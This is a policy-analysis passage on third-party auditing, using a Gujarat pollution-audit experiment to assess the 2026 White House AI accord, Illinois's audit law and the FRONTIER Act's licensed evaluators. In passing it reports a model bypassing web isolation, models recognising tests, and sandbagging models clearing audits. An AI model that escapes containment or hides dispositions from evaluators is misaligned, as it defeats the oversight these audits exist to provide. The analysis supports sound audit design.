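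*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, for the reform. The other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

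For plants in the reformed group, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors by accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

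Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the ordinary arrangement. They didn't tell the auditors beforehand or pass the results to the regulator. The researchers could then compare, for both groups, what auditors had reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

| | Ordinary arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
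| Auditors' readings of smoke particles that fell just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for smoke particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. They also failed to identify some very clean plants, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a routine pass than to take a sample.

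These results allow a rough estimate of the false-pass rate, the share of over-limit readings that auditors passed. The engineers found that about 44% of all readings in the ordinary group were over the limit. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, they passed about 65% of the over-limit readings in that group and about 14% under the reform. The chance that a passing reading was really over the limit fell from about one in three to about one in twelve.

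### What caused the change

Plants were assigned to the reform at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the reform made auditors report more truthfully. Better auditors might still have volunteered for the reformed work, so Duflo and colleagues also looked at firms that audited plants in both groups. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the reform. Its staff and certificate were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

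All the auditors were certified, so the experiment did not test whether certifying auditors is better than leaving them uncertified. Without certification, the ordinary reports might have been even worse. The threat of losing a certificate may also have helped the reform succeed. A regulator can make little use of its power to decertify auditors for false reports if it cannot learn which reports are false, so auditors had more to lose once somebody was checking their readings.

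The experiment also cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurement together. When the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution jumped in the reformed group and not in the ordinary group, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. But other things could have changed at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison. Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforced one another. If the reform had only raised fees, auditors could easily have pocketed the money, and if it had only added repeat measurements, they would still have depended on plants for their next job.

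False reports are not always evidence of false assurance. The regulator in Gujarat thought the audits too unreliable to use for enforcement, so it lacked information good enough to act on. It gave most of the audits only a cursory review. Factory owners even went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audit requirement on the ground that the regulator was not following up on the reports. People outside the system might have been more trusting, but the study did not cover them.

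Some plants became cleaner when the information improved. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than at plants in the ordinary group. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of this difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

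An accurate audit reduces a danger only if someone acts on the result. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, from 57% to about 60%, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator ordered or threatened closure or disconnection in more than 70% of cases where an inspection found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it found less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Auditors also became much more truthful about air pollution, but the air got no measurably cleaner.

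Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade if auditors and the engineers who check them began to collude. According to the research funder 3ie (2019), the regulator approved random allocation of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced the changes in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

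### Choosing and paying an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator that depends on developers for work has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Paying evaluators from a central fund and having an outside body assign them would weaken that incentive, which is relevant to the payment rules in current American bills. But the two regions in the experiment had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, while there are only a few frontier developers and few outsiders able to examine their models.

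An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of research at Anthropic, and if the evaluator changed every year, each new one would have to start again. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Central payment would also leave the developer in control of access. METR depends on Anthropic for access even though Anthropic does not pay it.

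### Why a second measurement worked for smoke

The repeat measurements in Gujarat were useful because a chimney's emissions have a true value, the weight of particles per cubic metre of gas, that can be measured again. The legal limit was 150 milligrams. Two honest engineers who visit ten days apart will get somewhat different readings because a factory's output varies. But these differences should go in both directions, so chance is a poor explanation when the auditors' readings are consistently lower across many plants.

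In both groups, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so managers could switch on a filter or run the boiler more gently for the day. Such temporary cleaning, rather than false reporting, may explain some of the gap between the two sets of readings, but probably only a little. It is unlikely to have brought 73% of plants to just under the limit, and plants in the reformed group had the same chance to prepare, yet their auditors' reports were much closer to the repeat measurements. The unannounced visits avoided this problem because managers did not know when to clean up.

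An AI evaluation is easier to repeat than a smoke reading in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and a second evaluator can run the same tests on it with the same settings. Repeating the tests would expose an evaluator who had invented results or skipped tests, just as repeat visits exposed the auditors in Gujarat. Regular checks of this kind might also have caught TRUSTe's missing reviews much sooner.

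Surprise is harder to reproduce in an AI audit. An unannounced visit hides the date from managers, but a model that can recognise tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 often could, does so from clues in the test itself. It could therefore mislead both evaluators in the same way. To match an unannounced visit, the second evaluator would have to observe the model during real work or build a test that the model could not distinguish from real work.

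Pay for accuracy would run into the same difficulty. In Gujarat, an auditor's score was the average difference between the auditor's readings and the repeat measurements, with zero meaning perfect agreement. If a regulator paid AI evaluators this way, they would earn most by agreeing with whoever checked them. An evaluator who used a new method to find a hidden behaviour would be scored as inaccurate and paid less if the checker's older tests had missed it. Scoring evaluators on models with planted faults would avoid this problem.

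## The White House accord and Illinois law: outside auditors without accreditation

The auditors in Gujarat needed a certificate from the state regulator, yet under the ordinary arrangement they passed most of the readings that were over the limit. Two American arrangements of 2026 don't require auditors to be licensed or accredited. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. These arrangements are a useful baseline for judging accreditation, because a credential can't have caused any false assurance that arises under them.

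### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

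The accord has four commitments. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. Finally, an independent committee of the board should oversee the work and receive reports from the internal and external auditors.

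Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several signatories' companies already had some of these practices. But having a control does not mean that it works. In August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An outside auditor who tried to defeat such a mechanism could learn much more than one who only confirmed that it existed.

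The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company might still face a deception case if it announced an audit it had never commissioned, just as TRUSTe faced one over its missing reviews. But it would keep its promise even if it commissioned a weak audit, as long as it described the audit accurately.

### The December deadlines

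The accord contained no dates. The administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, later agreed on some dates with the six companies, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
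| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Have its own minimum standards for these controls in force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. An auditor that starts early could help a company write better standards, but would then be reviewing its own advice. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from doing so, but the accord has no such rule.

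The accord names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). About ten days before the signing, Anthropic had picked the consulting firm Accenture for third-party safety evaluations (Chen, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, 2026). Accenture may well be suitable, but the accord gives outsiders no criteria for judging whether it is, or whether METR or an accounting firm would be better.

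The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. That organisation could define who qualifies as an auditor, but the audited companies would then help decide how strict their auditors must be.

### Two ways to keep the same promise

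Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, welcomed the accord but objected that it does not say who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The December deadlines did not fill these gaps or specify what the auditor must examine and what, if anything, the company must publish.

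Two audits could differ widely. Suppose two developers each offer a model through 20 routes, such as a public app, an API and a platform for contractors. At both companies, the filter against questions about weapons has stopped working on one route, and nobody has noticed. Anthropic had a real fault of this kind when filters were missing on its contractors' platforms.

The first developer hires the consultancy that helped design its filters. The consultants read the policy, interview two managers and try forbidden questions on two of the 20 routes, chosen at random. Only one route is faulty, so they have a 90% chance of missing it. The second developer hires a firm with no other ties to it, which tests all 20 routes with forbidden questions and finds the fault.

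Both developers have kept their promise to hire an external auditor. The first can probably announce that outside experts found its controls working, while the second has to explain an embarrassing result. A customer who sees only the two announcements would wrongly prefer the first.

The weaker audit would also be cheaper. Another professional auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Such undercutting happened in Gujarat, where some auditors charged a quarter of what proper sampling would have cost.

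Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules because Schellman, as her article discloses, sells accredited AI audits. It also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Her criticism is still correct, because anyone can see that the accord lacks these definitions. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, transparent methods and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". These would probably have disqualified the consultancy in the example, but they would not guarantee that its replacement tried all 20 routes, because an accredited audit of a management system does not have to include such a test.

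There is a reasonable case for leaving some of this open, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The Center for Democracy and Technology adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A detailed list of tests written in September could have been obsolete by the time the auditors started. But this doesn't justify leaving conflicts of interest undefined, because other kinds of auditors have had rules about them for decades.

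### What Illinois requires of auditors

Illinois law answers more of these questions. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the laws in California and New York contain no comparable audit requirement. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later.

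The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. No official checks a firm's competence before it starts work, and there are few accepted standards. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary 2023 framework as the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk.

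Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares presumably counts, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a consultancy that earns money by installing the developer's models for other clients. The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did.

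The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. It may make auditors read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specify whether auditors can run their own tests on a model. Auditors could argue that they need to, but the developer could reply that its records are enough to show whether it followed its procedures.

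The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the relevant section of the Act, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also list the auditors, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. In the invented example above, readers of such a report might at least have learned that the consultants had tried only two routes.

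Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the Act gives them no routine right to the full report. The Act also sets no separate deadline for the auditor to finish, so a late report delays publication.

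### Following one's own rules

The Illinois audit tests compliance with the section of the Act that requires a developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer handles ten matters, such as securing its models' weights and managing risks from its internal use of AI. It also describes the thresholds the developer uses to decide when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what the developer does about models that cross them. The Act does not set those thresholds.

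Suppose two developers each have a model that helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task in 30% of attempts. One developer's framework requires extra safeguards above 20%, so it adds them. The other's requires them only above 50%, so it releases its model without them. Both auditors can truthfully report that their client followed its framework. If 30% is dangerous, readers who take the second report as evidence of safety are falsely assured, even though the auditor was competent and honest and the report was accurate.

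A developer can also violate its framework without making anything more dangerous, for instance by skipping a duplicate test. Compliance is evidence of safety only to the extent that the framework is good.

Descriptions of the law already blur this distinction. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models". That fairly summarizes the law's purpose, but the Act requires an audit of a developer's compliance. Sales teams will probably shorten the description the same way, since a law firm has done so in a client briefing.

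METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey and decided that it did not support the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. If a framework called for such a survey, a compliance auditor might check only that the developer had carried it out and reported the answers. The Illinois requirement to assess internal controls might lead a conscientious auditor to check the developer's conclusion too, but an auditor could interpret the requirement more narrowly.

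The audit also covers only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An incident that injured 40 people and caused less than $1 billion in property damage would fall below that threshold.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why the California law that inspired those in New York and Illinois lets developers write their own frameworks. Developers have much of the technical expertise, and rules written too early could entrench policies that don't work. The state therefore trusts developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Illinois adds an outside auditor, who could catch a developer that quietly skipped a promised test.

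Publication helps too, since critics can compare developers' thresholds, and a developer must publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. But Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. An auditor can easily tell whether a company ran a test on every model before release, but can hardly find a breach of a promise to "take appropriate precautions".

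### Who would notice a misleading audit

| Source of false assurance | Who could notice under the accord | Who could notice in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow audit that sounds broad | The board committee; outsiders only if the company publishes the scope | Readers of the redacted report |
| An unqualified or conflicted auditor | The board committee; outsiders if the company names the auditor | Readers of the redacted report; the attorney general |
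| A careless or dishonest audit | The board committee or the company's staff | The company's staff; a later auditor |
| Weak safety rules, faithfully followed | The board committee; outsiders only if the company publishes the rules | Anyone who reads the published framework |
| A fault that no available test can find | Probably nobody, until the fault does harm or someone invents a better test | Probably nobody, until the fault does harm or someone invents a better test |

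An accreditor could help most when an auditor is unqualified, careless or dishonest, or has a conflict of interest. Under the accord, board members of the company that hired the auditor are best placed to notice these problems. Illinois protects safety staff who report violations, but its penalties apply to developers, not auditors. If a developer hired a firm with an obvious conflict of interest, the attorney general could argue that the developer had not obtained the independent audit the law requires, and seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The auditor would have no licence to lose and could keep working for other developers.

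Even without accreditation, auditors might do careful work to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition points to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if someone discovers the bad audit, and in Enron's case the discovery came too late for investors.

Accreditation would do less to fix weak frameworks or missing tests. It could make these problems worse if readers gave a compliance report more weight because an accredited firm had signed it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example, saying the law's scope is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

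Readers may also trust an audit too much when the auditor has no credential, since "independent external auditor" already sounds authoritative. There is no evidence yet of how much they will trust these audits. The accord's auditors don't have to be in place until the end of December 2026, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

Other states are moving towards credentials. The Transparency Coalition reports that California lawmakers have created a registry of AI auditors and barred unregistered firms from offering audits, while Virginia is studying a licensing system. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports were equivalent. The accord would probably not qualify, because it creates no regulatory requirements, but a federal law licensing evaluators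 might qualify.

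## The FRONTIER Act: would licensing evaluators help or harm?

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the licences and could revoke them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and hoped to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In early September, LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

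*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, but the sponsors could reintroduce it.

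### Who would have to hire a licensed evaluator

The bill covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and sorts them into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit by an auditor who needs no licence |
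| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far but points out two loopholes. A developer needs an IVO only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a company that spent $30 billion on research before selling anything would be exempt. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms could let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

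The compliance audit closely resembles Illinois's, in which an auditor can truthfully report that a developer followed its own weak rules. An IVO would have to judge whether the rules themselves are adequate, including the thresholds at which a developer adds safeguards.

However, the bill sets an unusual standard for "adequate". It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model could meet the standard. Few people who read that an IVO had found the risk mitigation "acceptable" would guess that it had accepted a 5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The definition doesn't require anything stricter, though the Under Secretary's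 regulations might.

### What evaluators could see and publish

METR depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access, but an IVO would have a legal right to staff, systems, unredacted records and anything else reasonably necessary for its work. The developer could impose security rules only if they were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer that refused access would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. The access clause does not list permission to train a model. Training exposed one of the sandbaggers in the British auditing game, and an IVO could argue that it needs this permission too.

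The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would have to describe the scope of the work, the period covered, the materials and methods used, and anything that limited the IVO's ability to assess the developer. The person in charge would have to certify that the report left out nothing material. The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. By contrast, Anthropic could have suppressed some of METR's reviews.

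After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. If new information overturns a favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. These rules address sign-offs that go out of date when a developer changes its model.

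The public would see a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of the developer receiving it. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary, for instance to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. If the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days and could read the full report. No such official was available to review the redactions in METR's assessment of research at Anthropic.

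The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, check that the developer had fixed a problem, or follow up after an incident. The bill does not set a minimum number of these assessments or require a different IVO to do them.

### Methods good enough for a licence

An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep up with new technology. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that the whole plan is "adequate to ensure" that any model the IVO assesses will meet the bill's standard for mitigating catastrophic risk.

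Probably no one could honestly make the second finding today. The sandbagging game showed that a skilled team with generous access can clear the wrong model. Because Claude Opus 4.6 so often suspected it was being tested, Apollo Research could not say whether it was aligned. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* backed an earlier draft of the bill but admitted that "the tests don't exist yet". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objected that audits under an OpenAI plan would rely on methods nobody has developed.

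If the Under Secretary applied the requirement strictly, nobody would get a licence. Developers would then never have to hire an IVO, because that duty takes effect only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on work. An Under Secretary who wanted the system to start would therefore have a strong reason to be lenient. But a lenient finding would have the government endorse a claim that the evidence doesn't support, and people who read the licence might be the first to be falsely assured.

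Supporters could reply that "adequate" must mean adequate by the standards of the time, because regulators in every field use imperfect tests to make decisions. The bill lets the Under Secretary form expert panels to advise on licences and requires applicants to show how they will improve their methods. This is a reasonable defence of licensing, but not of the bill's wording. Congress could instead require a finding that the applicant is competent and independent, uses the best available methods and reports plainly what those methods cannot detect. A regulator could check this, and readers would not mistake the finding for a promise about the models.

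### Losing a licence

The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. Records or a recheck could supply the evidence for most of them.

| Finding | How the problem might come to light |
|---|---|
| The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | A comparison of the plan with the IVO's actual work |
| The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work | Its records; a recheck |
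| A change compromises its independence from the AI industry | Disclosures of its funding; journalism |
| Models it has verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation | An incident; a recheck; a better test |
| New technology has made its methods obsolete | Research; the IVO's own reports |
| It has failed to meet its duties under the bill's section on verification | Its records; complaints |

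The most ambitious provision covers models that fall short. An IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. An honest, competent IVO that missed a disposition no available test could have found would have no defence, and the bill would treat it as severely as one guilty of misconduct.

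This makes some sense, because the government should not keep vouching for an evaluator whose tests pass dangerous models, even if the evaluator is honest. But other IVOs would probably be using similar tests. If one lost its licence because those tests could not detect a hidden disposition, the others should lose theirs too, and the Under Secretary would have no one left to do the assessments. A regulator in that position might avoid making the finding.

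The rule could also distort the reports. An IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending a fix for each, which would make the serious warnings hard to find among the trivial ones. Candour would also be risky. If an IVO reported, as Apollo did, that a model's awareness of being tested had undermined its evidence, the Under Secretary would have grounds to find the IVO's methods obsolete. Congress could fix this by letting an IVO suspend its opinion without losing its licence, provided it did so promptly and publicly.

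Someone also has to notice when an approved model falls short. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a model's dangerous disposition may not have caused an incident yet. The Under Secretary would need staff who could find it before then, and the bill neither authorises money for the office nor gives it any special power to hire technical experts. King notes that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates advanced models. King urges Congress to invest heavily in the center.

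### What rechecks would catch

A calculation with invented numbers shows which kinds of bad audit the Under Secretary could catch. Suppose that the office rechecks a random 10% of assessments, and that a recheck exposes skipped work 90% of the time. An evaluator who always skips the work then has a 9% chance of exposure on each assessment, because 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The chance of exposure at least once in ten assessments is

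1 − (1 − 0.09)<sup>10</sup> = 61%.

Now suppose that the evaluator does all the work honestly but misses a well-hidden disposition in every model it assesses, and that a recheck exposes such a disposition only 5% of the time. The chance of exposure on each assessment falls to 0.5%, and over ten assessments it is

1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>10</sup> = 4.9%.

An evaluator who skips work would have a better-than-even chance of exposure after eight assessments. For the hidden disposition, it would take 139.

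Even the first figure is less impressive under the bill's timetable, because an IVO with one client that reported every six months would take five years to complete ten assessments. But the small number of developers makes a much higher rate of rechecking affordable. If five developers were in the top tier, their IVOs would produce about ten reports a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost around a million dollars or more, so rechecking all ten would cost roughly $10 million a year. If every report were rechecked, an evaluator who skipped work would have a 90% chance of being caught each time.

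Rechecking every assessment would help much less with hidden dispositions. If each recheck had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of exposure within ten assessments would rise from 4.9% at the original 10% recheck rate to 40%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since the rechecks would probably share the same blind spots. If instead there is a 5% chance that the office has a method that always succeeds, and it otherwise has none that works, the chance of exposure would rise only from 3.3% to 5%.

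The calculation also shows that the threat of losing a licence could deter evaluators from skipping work but would do little to encourage them to develop better methods. Suppose that skipping the work saves $200,000 per assessment and that an evaluator caught doing so loses its licence. With a 9% chance of exposure, skipping loses money on average if the licence is worth more than about $2.2 million in future profits. An established IVO could easily have that much to lose. Now suppose that an honest evaluator could spend the same $200,000 on a new method that would find the hidden disposition. With a 0.5% chance that anyone would notice the miss, the risk of losing its licence would justify the expense only if the licence were worth more than $40 million.

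The 90% figure depends on good records. The bill requires IVOs and developers to keep full reports and supporting materials for at least five years, which should help a checker see whether a test took place. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion article for accountants, argued that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. An IVO could check a developer's account of a training decision more easily against notes from that day than against recollections six months later.

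The Under Secretary could also test evaluators by giving them models with planted faults. The bill gives the office broad power to set licensing rules, so it could require such a test without a new law. The office would then learn of a high miss rate before the evaluator had passed any real model.

### Immunity from lawsuits

A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes. The one exception is that a person who suffers serious physical injury, or the representative of someone who dies, could sue if the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. They would have to prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They also could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

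The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That law requires more than recklessness: a deliberate act with a wrongful purpose, in knowing disregard of an obvious risk. An IVO that had carelessly ignored warning signs would be safe from claims. French courts ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate women with defective implants because it had been negligent, and those claims would have failed under a rule like this.

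Nobody could sue an IVO for purely financial losses from a catastrophe. If an IVO deliberately skipped its cyber tests and a model it had passed then caused $2 billion of damage to computer systems without injuring anyone, the victims would have no claim against the IVO. Since the immunity covers only catastrophic risks, with the same thresholds for harm as in Illinois, the IVO would apparently be less exposed to lawsuits over a large disaster than over a small one.

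Victims could still sue the developer, because the bill gives developers no such immunity. But in the implant case, the certifier's liability mattered because the manufacturer was insolvent, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt an AI company too.

The bill also forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, but it sets fines only for developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence, and its staff might be prosecuted under general laws against lying to the government. For ordinary carelessness, losing the licence would be almost the only penalty, which makes detection even more important.

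There is a serious case for giving evaluators some protection from liability. A small non-profit could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and probably could not find an insurer to cover one. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, argues that unlimited liability discourages evaluators from entering the field. It also says the aim is not to shield anyone from the consequences of shoddy work, but the bill's immunity would shield IVOs from many of those consequences. A cap on damages for negligence would keep evaluators solvent and still give victims' lawyers a reason to look for bad audits, as they did in France.

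### Is it too early for licences?

Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. It also admits, in its essay on evaluators, that the science of measuring AI is young, that the field lacks hard standards, and that existing credentials often prove very little. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that accreditation is the first thing he would build, because clients cannot tell which auditors can do the work. Immature methods make a licence less informative about models, but they also make it harder for buyers to recognise an incompetent evaluator without one, so they can be used to argue for or against licensing.

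The British government was more cautious in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025. It considered accrediting assurance firms but thought this premature while technical standards were still developing. It preferred to start by bringing experts together to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for the people who do the work. These could later support a scheme for certifying or registering individuals. The European think tank interface, in its *Position Statement*, instead asks the EU's AI Office to set up a clear accreditation scheme so that developers feel able to share sensitive information with evaluators.

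The British approach avoids officially endorsing weak methods, but for some time nobody would have the power to expel a dishonest firm. The FRONTIER Act would create that power quickly, with licensing rules due within 180 days of enactment. Congress could get most of the benefits of both by licensing evaluators on their conduct now and adding requirements on methods as the science improves.

Some critics fear that official standards would lock in today's methods. Manheim and colleagues argue that writing audit standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply while the technology changes. They want a standing board, like those in other industries, to keep revising the standards. King thinks the bill avoids this problem because it leaves technical choices to competing IVOs instead of setting detailed tests in law.

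King is largely right about the text of the bill. An IVO could replace an outdated test without losing its licence, because departing from its plan is grounds for revocation only if the departure seriously impairs the work. But the Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments. The bill requires yearly reviews of the rules for developers' safety frameworks, but it does not require regular reviews of these minimum requirements. If meeting the minimum were enough to keep clients and licences, evaluators might rarely do more. A yearly review of the minimum, informed by a board like the one Manheim and colleagues propose, would be a simple improvement.

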